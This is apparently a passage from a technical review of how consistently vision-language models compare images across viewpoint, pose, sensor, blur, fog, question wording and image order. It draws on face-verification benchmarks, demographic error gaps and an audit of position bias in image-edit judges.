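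*Same or Not?* (Marsili, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell if two photographs show the same physical object, such as one particular vase. The photographs come from shopping reviews, and people chose non-matching pairs that look alike, for example two white vases with slightly different shapes. Half of the 1,000 test pairs match. GPT-4o was right on 92.2% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 89.1%. The small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 70.4%, which rose to 88.9% after training on similar pairs, where the only feedback was whether its answer was right.

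The models did worse when they had to count how many of three candidates matched a reference. GPT-4o scored 71.2%. If it had judged each candidate separately with its usual accuracy, it would have got all three right about 78% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for the trained Qwen model, which scored 45.7%. Guessing would score 25%. Some of what the Qwen model learned seems to apply only to questions about a single pair.

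The photographs also differ in lighting and background, so these scores can't show how much of the difficulty comes from viewpoint. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) reports same-viewpoint and different-viewpoint comparisons separately, though it tests judgments of task progress rather than appearance. On one of its measures, GPT-5 scored 89.4 in both cases, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 83.9 with the same viewpoint to 50.7 with different ones. Prompting the Qwen model to reason first nearly closed the gap, with scores of 78.9 and 77.1. The effect of a viewpoint change therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

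Changes in an object's own shape also complicate comparison, and Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues tested such changes for materials under controlled conditions. When someone puts on a jacket, its shape and the viewpoint change at the same time.

### Same face or different face

Face verification is the most developed test of fine comparison across pose. The system decides whether two photographs show the same person. Most systems compute a similarity score and answer "same" if the score is at least a set threshold. Unlike in a left-or-right comparison, swapping the photographs should not change the answer.

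A system makes a false match when it accepts two different people as the same person, and a false non-match when it rejects two photographs of one person. Suppose two frontal photographs of Anna score 80, a frontal photograph and a profile of her score 50, and frontal photographs of Anna and her cousin score 60. With a threshold of 70, the system wrongly rejects Anna's profile. With a threshold of 45, it accepts the profile but also accepts the cousin. No threshold gets all three pairs right, because the change of pose lowers the score for two photographs of Anna below the score for Anna and her cousin.

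Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases false non-matches. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. It is 0% for a perfect system and about 50% for guessing. For security uses, testers usually fix the false match rate at a low level, such as 1%, and report the true match rate, the share of genuine pairs that the system accepts.

### From front to profile

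Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, asked open models yes-or-no questions about pairs of faces. Each test set has 6,000 pairs, half of them of the same person. LFW is a standard collection of ordinary photographs from the web, and CPLFW is a version with large differences in pose. CFP has photographs of 500 celebrities, with one set of frontal pairs and another that pairs a frontal view with a profile. The table gives accuracy for some of the models.

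| Model | LFW | CPLFW, different poses | CFP, both frontal | CFP, frontal and profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3% | 75.3% | 93.1% | 86.9% |
| FaceLLM-8B | 90.7% | 73.5% | 84.9% | 80.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 87.9% | 72.3% | 81.8% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 79.3% | 66.2% | 83.0% | 69.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Specialised recogniser, trained on photographs | 99.8% | 92.1% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
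| Specialised recogniser, trained on synthetic faces | 98.3% | 85.6% | 98.9% | 92.2% |

Differences in pose made the task harder for every model that could do it at all. The two CFP sets give the cleaner comparison because both draw on the same 500 people. Qwen2-VL-7B, the best vision-language model overall, made errors on 6.9% of the frontal pairs and 13.1% of the frontal-and-profile pairs. The better specialised recogniser made errors on 0.01% and 1.7%, respectively. It was more accurate on frontal-and-profile pairs than any vision-language model was on frontal pairs.

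The two CFP sets contain different pairs, so they can't show how many answers would change if one person turned their head. Accuracy also doesn't show which errors increased, because a model that answers "no" to most profile pairs could score the same as one that often mistakes different people in profile for the same person. Since the people in CFP are celebrities, a model might sometimes recognise them without comparing the two faces.

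Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *FaceLLM*, made FaceLLM-8B by training InternVL3 on about 88,000 questions and answers describing faces, with answers from ChatGPT. They trained only the language model and left the vision encoder unchanged. Accuracy rose by three points on frontal pairs but by only one on frontal-and-profile pairs. The vision encoder's output may lack the information needed to compare faces across poses, although training on descriptions of single faces was unlikely to teach the model much about matching two.

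### Photographs from different sensors

Changing the sensor can alter a face's appearance more than changing the pose. A near-infrared photograph looks much like a black-and-white one, but a thermal camera records heat from the skin, so complexion and eye colour largely disappear. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2026) asked open models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that an ordinary photograph and an image from another sensor showed the same person. They used 1,000 matching and 1,000 non-matching pairs per dataset. The table gives the equal error rate, followed by the true match rate with false matches held at 1%.

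| Second photograph | Qwen3-VL-8B | Recogniser trained on ordinary photographs | Recogniser adapted to other sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared | 2.9% / 85.7% | 0.0% / 100% | 0.0% / 100% |
| Short-wave infrared | 12.1% / 13.0% | 0.7% / 99.5% | 0.2% / 99.8% |
| Thermal | 28.8% / 4.0% | 22.5% / 30.3% | 5.8% / 82.0% |

The equal error rate alone overstates Qwen3-VL-8B's performance. On a second near-infrared dataset, its equal error rate was again 2.9%, but its true match rate was only 35.1%. A few non-matching pairs with very high scores raise the threshold so far that most genuine pairs fall below it.

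Giving the model one matching and one non-matching pair as examples didn't reliably help. The equal error rate rose from 2.9% to 8.8% for near-infrared images and from 12.1% to 28.2% for short-wave infrared, and stayed at 28.8% for thermal images. These results come from a single dataset of 51 people. Some other models gave no usable score for up to 11% of pairs, and the error rates exclude those pairs.

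### Averaging over several photographs

If one photograph of a person is in profile or badly lit, others may make up for it. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) compared two sets of photographs by asking a model to score the similarity of each photograph in one set to each photograph in the other, then averaging the scores. This takes m × n questions for sets of m and n photographs.

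Averaging helps less than the number of questions suggests. With nine photographs in each set there are 81 scores, but a blurred photograph affects nine of them. If each score contains some noise from the first photograph, some from the second and some from the particular pairing, with variances A, B and E, the variance of the mean is

A/m + B/n + E/(mn)

When comparisons are averaged across nine photographs on each side, the variance from individual photographs falls to a ninth, and only the variance specific to each pairing falls to an 81st. Averaging doesn't reduce an error common to every photograph. If all the photographs of one person are profiles, for example, it won't supply the missing frontal view.

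FaceLLM-8B had an equal error rate of 5.1% on IJB-C, where the sets average 20 images and video frames, and 29.5% on RFW, where they average 3.6. Öztürk and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of images. That is plausible, but the datasets also contain different people and photographs. Drawing sets of one, three and nine images of the same people from IJB-C would be a better test. The method is also slow, with each model needing about 20 days on a high-end processor for at most 10,000 comparisons.

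Even with averaging, a strict threshold rejects many genuine pairs. On IJB-C, FaceLLM-8B accepted 98.0% of genuine pairs when the threshold let through 10% of false pairs, 71.8% when it let through 1%, and 24.0% when it let through 0.1%. Three of the eight models had scores too coarse to reach the 0.1% level. If a model gives nearly every similar-looking pair a 90, no threshold can separate those pairs.

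A tester could photograph each jacket from several angles and average the answers over all the pairs. This would give a more stable answer about which is darker, but a consistency test measures the variation between pairs, so the tester should report that variation along with the average.

### Differences between demographic groups

Öztürk and colleagues also compared error rates between ethnic groups on RFW, which has equal numbers of pairs from four groups. All eight models had their highest equal error rate on African faces. For FaceLLM-8B it was 35.3%, compared with 21.2% for the group with the lowest rate. The five models also in the earlier 2025 benchmark by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel were least accurate on African faces there too. InternVL3-8B, which was only in the earlier benchmark, did slightly worse on Asian faces than on African faces. The better specialised recogniser was right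 on at least 97.7% of pairs in every group.

The five models tested in both studies made the fewest errors on Caucasian faces in the 2025 study and on Asian faces in the 2026 study. Different prompts might explain the reversal, but the later study may have swapped the two labels. Qwen2-VL-7B's error rates were 34.5% for Asian faces and 23.3% for Caucasian faces in 2025, compared with 24.4% for Asian faces and 34.6% for Caucasian faces in 2026. Until someone checks the labels, only the finding about African faces seems reliable.

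These group figures also understate the problem, because each uses a threshold suited to that group, while a real system normally uses one threshold for everybody. At a shared threshold, FaceLLM-8B's highest false match rate for any group on RFW was 4.76 times its lowest, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. This implies rates of about 13% for the lowest group and 60% for the highest.

On IJB-C, five of the eight models had their highest equal error rate on Caucasian faces. But the differences between ethnic groups were mostly small (FaceLLM-8B's error rates ranged from 4.0% to 5.5%), and some may be due to chance, because three of the four groups had only 670 to 800 comparisons each. Differences between men and women were generally smaller.

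A model can also look fair because it is bad at the task. Ovis1.5-Llama3-8B had nearly equal false match rates across the groups on RFW, but its equal error rate was 49.2%, which is close to random guessing for every group.

All eight models had 8 billion parameters or fewer and were tested with only one wording of the question. None of the three face-matching studies tested closed models, because of dataset licences or to avoid sending people's faces to another company. Larger and newer models may well make fewer errors, but these results don't show whether the gaps between groups would shrink too.

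## Image quality: blur, contrast and resolution

A poor photograph may lack the detail needed to answer a question, even when the lighting and viewpoint stay the same. The software that prepares the image for the model can also remove detail. A consistency test has to distinguish both losses from the model's mistakes in comparing appearance.

### From the camera to the visual tokens

Suppose the black jacket has fine grey stripes, the charcoal jacket is plain, and the question is "Which jacket is striped?" In a sharp phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, the black and grey bands are each 4 pixels wide, with a brightness of 20 for black and 60 for grey. The charcoal jacket has a brightness of 40 throughout.

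A camera can fail to record the stripes for several reasons. Poor focus spreads each point of the scene over a small disc, and camera shake smears it along a line. If the image drifts across the stripes at 160 pixels per second during a 1/20-second exposure, each point smears over 8 pixels, the combined width of one black and one grey band. Every pixel then averages to 40, the same value as the plain jacket.

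Noise, the random variation between pixels, is worst in dim light. It can hide a faint weave but hardly affects the overall shade, because averaging 10,000 pixels reduces a random error of 10 units to 0.1. Compression mostly discards fine, faint variation to save space, and rounding to 256 brightness levels also removes some. Rounding errors are often larger than the faintest contrast people can detect, so Cai, Yin and colleagues had to feed unrounded values to the image encoders they tested in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025).

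Many systems then shrink the picture. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, limited each image to 448² pixels, or about 200,000. Within that limit, the phone photograph shrinks to about 517 by 388 pixels. Each new pixel averages a block 7.7 pixels wide, which covers nearly one black band and one grey band. The striped jacket's pixel values therefore end up between 39 and 41, although someone viewing the photograph on the phone would still see the stripes clearly.

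Some systems avoid this by tiling, which means cutting the picture into pieces and encoding each one separately. The table shows what happens to a 4-pixel band in each case. Stripes stay visible only if each band is at least one pixel wide.

| Preparation | Picture shrinks by a factor of | Width of the band afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 pixels |
| Twelve tiles of 448 by 448 pixels | 2.2 | 1.8 pixels |
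| One picture of at most 448² pixels | 7.7 | 0.5 pixels |
| Two photographs joined, same limit | 10.9 | 0.4 pixels |

The last row may help explain why GPT-5-main did slightly worse when Kim and colleagues joined the two images into one.

Twelve tiles produce twelve times as many visual tokens as one, so limiting the number of tokens also limits detail. With patches 14 pixels wide, the single small picture gives about 1,000 patches. If the bridge module merges them in blocks of four, each token represents a square more than 200 pixels across in the original photograph.

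*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that encoders with a fixed input size lose fine detail to blur more readily than systems that adjust their resolution. But tiling can preserve only detail that is in the file, so it can't undo a camera's blur. If a closed model's image preprocessing is unknown, a tester can draw stripes of decreasing width and find the width at which the model can no longer distinguish them from plain grey.

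### When "cannot tell" is the right answer

If blur only softens the stripes, the model should still answer correctly because the image contains enough detail to compare the jackets. But when blur turns both jackets the same grey, that detail is lost and the right answer is "cannot tell", as it is when a logo is out of view. Forcing a choice in such cases makes the model guess, and its guesses are then misreported as inconsistency.

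Blur can lower a model's consistency even when the model makes no avoidable mistakes. Suppose blur removes the details needed to compare 20 of 100 pairs. A model that compares perfectly when it has those details will repeat its answer on the other 80 pairs and, by guessing between two answers, on about 10 of the 20. Its raw consistency is about 90%, or about 0.80 after correction for chance.

The tester should therefore sort the altered pairs before running the model, using the same pixel measurements and human checks as for any other alteration. People should also look at both the full photograph and a copy shrunk to the model's input size. If they can answer only from the full photograph, shrinking it has removed the detail needed to answer. The model's best answer is then "cannot tell", but the system has still failed the user, because the original photograph showed enough detail.

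An unchanged answer isn't always a good sign. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), three open models often gave the same answer at all seven increasing levels of blur, even when object outlines were no longer distinguishable. Many of these answers were correct, but the models probably weren't using the detail that the blur removed to answer those questions.

Fauzan and Surya tested whether models' confidence falls when an image no longer shows enough to answer a question. They added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small open models, with 2 to 5 billion parameters, which of four objects was inside a red box. Qwen3-VL-2B was right on 99% of the clear images, 74% when visibility was 15.6 metres, 38% at 7.8 metres and 25% at 3.9 metres, the score expected from guessing. The distances are approximate because a program estimated the depth of each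 scene. At about 2 metres, the model still gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.81 and stated an average confidence of 90%. Asking it to report low confidence when the image was unclear didn't help.

Giving the models an option to decline worked better, but its wording mattered. At 7.8 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" on 85% of questions, but "I don't know" on only 53%. The larger Qwen3-VL-4B was sometimes too cautious. With the longer wording, its rate of declining had already risen halfway to 100% at about 20 metres, while its accuracy did not fall halfway to chance until about 12 metres. SmolVLM2 chose the longer option on 96% of the clear images, so testers also need to try the option on unaltered pairs.

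On yes-or-no questions, four of the five models used the longer option at most 10% of the time at 7.8 metres. When they had to choose between yes and no in the thickest fog, models almost always answered "No". For the jackets, it is therefore probably better to offer "left", "right" or "cannot tell, the images are too unclear" than yes or no, although these results come from identifying single objects.

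*Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) degrades each medical image in fourteen steps, ending in solid black, and asks every question with and without an "I don't know" option. Running both versions on jackets would show which answer a model favors when it must choose and whether it declines to answer when it can. But adding the option also changes the prompt, so differences between the runs don't come only from the model's response to missing evidence.

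### When only one photograph is poor

Shoppers often compare a sharp catalogue picture with their own snapshot. A defect in only one picture can bias the comparison even if the same defect in both would not. Haze, or a greasy fingerprint on the lens, adds a veil of pale light. In the formula that Fauzan and Surya used for fog, the light reaching the camera is

J × t + B × (1 − t)

Here J is the light from the jacket, t is the share of it that gets through, and B is the brightness of the veil. The table uses t = 0.9 and B = 0.8, with the black jacket reflecting 0.05 units of light and the charcoal one 0.10.

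| Photographs with the veil | Black jacket | Charcoal jacket | Which looks darker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.10 | Black |
| Both | 0.125 | 0.17 | Black |
| Black jacket only | 0.125 | 0.10 | Charcoal |
| Charcoal jacket only | 0.05 | 0.17 | Black |

The black cloth is darker in every row, but it looks lighter when the veil covers only that jacket. Someone who tested only the last row would wrongly conclude that haze was harmless.

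Blur hardly changes the average shade of a jacket, but it can hide scuffs and so affect comparisons of texture or wear. Blurring each photograph in turn separates this effect from a general preference for left or right. Suppose a model calls the left jacket more worn in 50% of a balanced set of pairs when both photographs are sharp, 35% when the left one is blurred and 65% when the right one is. In both blurred conditions, the model picks the jacket in the sharper photograph 15 percentage points more often than when both are sharp. Blurring both photographs at once would largely hide this bias.

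If only one photograph lacks the evidence, the other may still settle the question. Suppose the question is which jacket contains more wool, and the label on the right jacket is unreadable. The question can't be answered if the left jacket's label lists 60% wool, but if it lists 100%, the right jacket can't contain more. The tester has to work out the correct answer for each such pair.

### How faint a pattern models can detect

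*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* tested eight open models on patterns made by filtering random noise to a set spatial frequency, which is the number of light and dark cycles in a given width. A fine weave has a higher spatial frequency than a broad stripe. The tests used 160 contrast levels from 0 to 0.8 and 25 wordings of a yes-or-no question. For each combination, each model answered the question about roughly ten images. Every image had fresh noise, so the results don't give a repeat flip rate.

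The experimenters then fitted a psychometric function to the share of "yes" answers at each contrast c:

share of "yes" = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β)

The fit gives the scale α and the shape β. The threshold is the contrast at which half the answers are "yes", and sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold. For example, if α = 0.1 and β = 2, the threshold is 0.083 and the sensitivity is 12.

People are most sensitive at medium frequencies. The correlation between a model's sensitivity curve and the human one ranged from 0.31 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.86 for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. LLaVA-1.5-7B came closest to people's overall level of sensitivity, but its correlation was only 0.54. Most models were less sensitive than people to coarse patterns. Comparing the curves' shapes requires assuming a viewing distance, since a model has none. Cai and colleagues made a similar assumption and called it arbitrary.

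The wording of the question affected the results considerably, most for the InternVL2.5 models and least for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Some of this variation comes from differences in what the questions mean. The wordings included "Is there a noise on the image?" and "Is there a design on the image?", and a person looking at filtered noise could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second. The fitted curve also has to start at zero, so a model that tends to answer "yes" even to a blank image would appear very sensitive. Showing two images and asking which one contains the pattern would reduce both problems.

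The curves did predict how image damage affected the two InternVL3 models, whose accuracy at classifying photographs fell most when the experimenters removed the spatial frequencies to which the models were most sensitive.

Cai and colleagues compared the output of 45 image encoders for a patterned image and a plain one, so wording played no part. The encoders tended to respond less than people do to low contrast, and they lost sensitivity faster than people as images got darker. Cai and colleagues suggest that training photographs, which are mostly well exposed, contain little information in their dark areas. If so, black and charcoal cloth would be especially hard to compare in an underexposed photograph.

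### Product photographs taken by blind people

The best evidence on real image defects comes from *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI. The study began with a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people who use AI to describe images. About two thirds would rely mainly on AI to read a food label, but only 31% would do so to compare the details of two products.

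The study then tested four models on 1,859 product photographs from VizWiz, a collection of pictures taken by blind people. Of these, 729 had no image defects and 1,130 had at least one. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety.

| Defect | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
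| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Poor framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| All photographs with defects | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

In most of these errors, the models failed to use evidence that could be recovered from the photograph. Garg and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least three of five crowdworkers had been able to caption it and the researchers themselves could identify the product, sometimes by searching online. The models often gave a specific wrong answer. For example, Gemini described a blurred photograph of kidney beans as a can of sliced strawberries. The prompt may have encouraged such answers by telling the models to avoid vague language.

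The study measures identification, not comparison, and Garg and colleagues left out clothing because it was hard to verify. The good and poor photographs show different products, so the table doesn't show how often a worse photograph of the same product would change the answer. One example suggests that small differences between photographs matter. All four models failed to identify a blurred, rotated box of medicine with half of the first letter out of frame, but three identified it in another photograph that showed the whole letter. Some of that change could be chance, because the study used one caption per photograph at a temperature of 1.

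### Benchmarks of damaged images

Damaging images artificially lets researchers compare a model's answers to the same question before and after. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of alteration, most at three strengths, to single-image questions. It tested 11 models, all open, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The table gives the loss of accuracy on 869 MMBench questions for the nine models in the main comparison, though the compression figures cover only some of them.

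| Alteration | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong JPEG compression, Qwen and InternVL models | 0.3 to 0.6 points |
| Strong darkening | 1.6 points on average |
| Mild "glass blur", which scrambles nearby pixels | 8.1 points on average |
| Strong elastic warping | 23 to 29 points |
| Strong "upsample", a resampling setting | 26 to 34 points |

How bad an image looks is therefore a poor predictor of how much it harms a model's performance. Saxena and colleagues suggest that warping and resampling disrupt the small image patches the encoder processes, while compression and darkening leave their layout intact. That is plausible, but strong resampling may also remove the visual information needed for the task. Testing people on the same degraded images would help separate the two explanations. Mild glass blur also did more harm than strong glass blur, which is odd enough that the blur settings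 are worth checking.

Questions that compared attributes were among the worst affected, losing 5.3 points on average across all the alterations. Under mild alterations, overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, but more answers changed than this suggests, with 1.8% going from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right. In *PARC*, models kept 89% of their answers under blur, but this result applies only to the kind and strength of blur tested.

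Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, reach a different conclusion about compression. They report that compression and motion blur "dramatically degrade" performance. The disagreement could be due to the strength of the compression, the tasks, which included writing captions as well as answering questions, or both.

Labels such as "mild" and "strong" make these results hard to compare. Fauzan and Surya converted the five levels of a widely used fog test into distances and found typical visibilities from 110 down to 55 metres. No level changed any model's accuracy by more than 5 points, and all five are far clearer than the fog that reduced the models to guessing.

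## Question wording and image order

Rewording the question or swapping the order of the two photographs can change a model's answer, even when the photographs themselves stay the same. These changes are the easiest to test because they require no new lighting or image editing. But the results are easy to score incorrectly, because the correct answer may stay the same, reverse, or be unrelated to the original one.

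### Three kinds of wording change

| Change | New version of "Which jacket is darker?" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Of these jackets, which is the darker one?" | Stays |
| Reversed question | "Which jacket is lighter in colour?" | Reverses |
| Changed criterion | "Which jacket is longer?" | Unrelated to the first answer |

The words "in colour" matter in the second row because "Which jacket is lighter?" could also be about weight, and a thin black jacket may weigh less than a thick charcoal one. Opposites written by a language model need the same check. Schmalfuss and colleagues gave their rewriting model an example that turns "Which bottle is more dented?" into "Which bottle is more intact?", but a cracked bottle without dents would be neither the more dented nor the more intact of the two.

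Rewording a question can also change its meaning by accident. "Which jacket looks darker here?" is about the photograph, so it is not a paraphrase of "Which jacket is made of darker cloth?"

### Eight ways to ask about a colour

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested eight wordings of one question, including "What color is the {object}?" and "Identify the color of the {object}." They used 100 images for each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The images showed familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. For each wording, the researchers checked whether the model gave a higher score, as its next word, to the colour shown ("blue") or to the object's usual colour ("yellow").

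On average, the other seven wordings gave the same result as the first on 93.9% of images. The researchers read the scores directly instead of sampling an answer, so random variation between repeats should explain almost none of the changes. On the full set of images, the three models favoured the colour in the picture 58%, 82% and 91% of the time, and unrelated answers in the same proportions would agree by chance on roughly 68% of images. Correcting for chance agreement gives a score of about 0.8, which is still good.

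The answer was the same under all eight wordings for 81.7% of images. If each of the seven rewordings had changed a random 6.1% of answers, only about 64% of images would have kept the same answer throughout. The rewordings therefore tended to change answers on the same images, probably ones where the two colours had similar scores.

Larger models were not always more consistent. Qwen2-VL-72B averaged 93% agreement, but InternVL2-26B averaged only 80%. The wordings "Can you tell me the color…" and "Describe the color…" accounted for much of InternVL2-26B's inconsistency. With these, it favoured the colour in the picture on 55 to 57% of images, compared with more than 76% for the other wordings. The scoring method may partly explain this. A natural reply to "Can you tell me…" begins with "Yes" or "The", so the scores for colour words as the first word of the reply may be a poor predictor of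 the colour the model would eventually name.

These questions ask for the colour of one object. Steady answers to them don't show that a model can compare two.

### When "bigger" becomes "smaller"

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested models on pictures that reverse the usual sizes of two objects. When they changed "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?", agreement was 48 to 54%. They conclude that the models match keywords instead of comparing sizes.

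They don't say whether "agreement" means repeating the first answer or correctly reversing it. With two possible answers, 48 to 54% under one definition is 46 to 52% under the other, so either way the answer to one question hardly predicts the answer to the other.

The keyword explanation is less certain. A model that ignored the word "smaller" would repeat its answer every time, so its agreement would be near 100% or near 0%, depending on how agreement is defined. Agreement near 50% could come from a model that answers at random when the question contains "smaller", or from one that always picks the object on the same side for those questions.

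Ordinary mistakes could also account for much of it. On the original size question, the same three models favoured the answer shown in the picture 64 to 76% of the time. If they were equally accurate on the "smaller" question, and their mistakes on the two questions were independent, they would reverse their answers on about 60% of pairs. The observed figures are lower, but with 100 images per model the margin of error is about ten points. The test is good evidence that these models' answers about size are unreliable, but it doesn't show whether they failed to detect the sizes, misread the question, or relied on general knowledge over the picture.

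The difficulty can also arise without images. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports that text-only language models were less accurate when asked which of two things, such as cities, was smaller than when asked which was larger. The gap shrank as models grew and was negligible for Qwen3-32B. Reversed questions may therefore cause less trouble for today's large models than for the older models in *PARC*, which reversed their answers only 57% of the time when an opposite word required it.

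Models can also contradict themselves on yes-or-no questions. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* tested models on visual illusions with pairs of opposite questions, such as "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?" The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to both questions, such as "No" twice, in 46.8% of cases. The study divides the remaining cases into those where both answers were right and those where both were wrong. Some models reliably reversed their answers but were still often wrong, and larger models did not always do better.

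### Captions with one word changed

In *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, Lee (2025) tested paraphrases and reversals on paired encoders, one for images and one for text, which score how well a caption fits a picture. They can't answer questions, but many vision-language models use the image half of one of these pairs as their vision encoder.

Lee used 40,000 photographs, each with five captions written by people. A program paraphrased each caption, for example by adding "a photo of", or flipped one word, such as a colour, to make the caption false. A good encoder should score a paraphrase nearly the same as the original and a flipped caption lower. The table gives results for four of the nine encoders.

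| Encoder | Average change after a paraphrase | Average drop after a colour flip | Original caption scored higher than its colour flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.021 | 87% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 83% |
| SigLIP2 base | 0.041 | 0.006 | 61% |
| SigLIP base | 0.055 | −0.017 | 48% |

The first two encoders behave roughly as they should, although for CLIP the wrong colour changes the score only about twice as much as a paraphrase does. Most of the paraphrases were also very simple. When Lee rearranged the sentence or replaced words with synonyms, the average score change for EVA02-CLIP rose from 0.004 to 0.009.

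SigLIP did no better than guessing, even when the flipped word named the object. Lee suggests this is because SigLIP learns to score each picture and caption separately, whereas CLIP learns to rank captions against one another. That may be right, but SigLIP classifies photographs well, so it should score "dog" above "cat" for a picture of a dog. A fault in how the test prepared the captions could also explain the result and would be worth checking for.

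These results are weak evidence about the vision-language models built on such encoders, because those models use only the image half. LLaVA-OneVision has a larger SigLIP vision encoder than Lee tested, and in the blue-banana experiment it favoured the colour in the picture 96% of the time, the best result among the smaller models.

### A changed criterion

If a reference photograph shows a black bomber jacket and the candidates are a black raincoat and a red bomber jacket, the raincoat is more similar in colour and the red jacket in shape. A model that picks the red jacket when asked about colour and again when asked about shape has ignored the criterion, but a tester who treated the two questions as paraphrases would call it consistent.

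Only cases where the two correct answers differ can show whether a model ignores the criterion. On these cases, such a model gets exactly one of the two questions right, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. The share of cases with both answers right distinguishes the two, since it is 0% for that model and 25% for guessing.

Each criterion needs its own correct answers, which have to come from people or measurements. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected about a million human judgements. They generated roughly 24,000 sets of three pictures that differed in several ways at once, and asked which picture was the odd one out in a named aspect, such as colour, pose or lighting. Five people judged each set for each aspect, and the researchers dropped the aspect for that set if three or more answered "can't tell". Even the strongest models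 they tested often disagreed with people about the named aspect. This test is more demanding than rewording a question, because the model has to pick out one difference and ignore others that may be more conspicuous.

### Four outcomes of an order swap

When the tester swaps the two photographs, a model that must choose "left" or "right" can respond in four ways.

| Answer with the black jacket on the left | Answer after the swap | Result |
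|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | Names the black jacket twice: consistent and right |
| Right | Left | Names the charcoal jacket twice: consistent and wrong |
| Left | Left | Names a different jacket each time |
| Right | Right | Names a different jacket each time |

A preference for the left image shows up as many more left-left results than right-right ones when the images are shown in both orders. Either result alone does not prove an order preference, because a model that guesses will produce each of them a quarter of the time.

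A preference for the left or right image makes a model's accuracy depend on where the correct image is. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of jackets twice, with the images swapped the second time, and the black jacket is always the correct answer. It picks the black jacket both times on 60 pairs, the charcoal jacket both times on 5, the left image both times on 30 and the right image both times on 5. It is therefore correct on 90 pairs when the black jacket is on the left, but on only 65 when the black jacket is on the right.

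*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) found gaps even larger than this in models asked which of two generated pictures people would prefer.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 61.5% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 | 88.7% | 56.1% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5% | 49.9% | 67.2% |

GPT-5's accuracy differed by 32.6 points between the two image orders, so it must have chosen the same position both times on at least 32.6% of pairs. A position preference can produce such a gap only if the preferred picture was usually in the same position in the original order. Testing in that order alone would have overestimated GPT-5's accuracy by 16 points.

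Order effects are sometimes smaller. *EditReward* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55.3% when the better of two edited pictures was on the left and 50.2% when it was on the right. The benchmark shuffles the order for each pair, which stops the bias from systematically favouring one image generator over another but doesn't correct any individual answer.

Combining the swap with a reversed question separates a side preference from a failure to take in the word "lighter".

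| | "Darker", black on left | "Darker", black on right | "Lighter", black on left | "Lighter", black on right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Left | Right | Right | Left |
| Always prefers the left | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Treats "lighter" as "darker" | Left | Right | Left | Right |

With the black jacket on the left, the two faulty models give identical answers. Swapping the image order distinguishes them, and would have made the "smaller" result much easier to interpret.

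*Where the Image Sits* (2026) notes that models that generate text tend to do worse when the image comes after the question than when it comes first. A tester should therefore keep the image and question in the same order while swapping the jackets.

### An audit of image-edit judges

Developers increasingly use vision-language models to judge which of two edited pictures better follows an instruction. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) audited five such judges. The order test used 616 pairs of edits. For each pair, the judge received the original picture, the instruction and both edits, and answered "A", "B" or "Tie". The researchers then repeated the requests with the two edits swapped, and separately with nothing changed.

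The open-weight model qwen3.5-plus reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after the swap, compared with 10.5% on identical repeats, so random variation explains only a small part of the effect. The reversal rate also exceeds the 50% expected from coin tosses, so the model must often have favoured a position. Huang and colleagues separately tested a sixth judge as a check. It reversed 45.5% of its verdicts after the swap and 1.2% on repeats.

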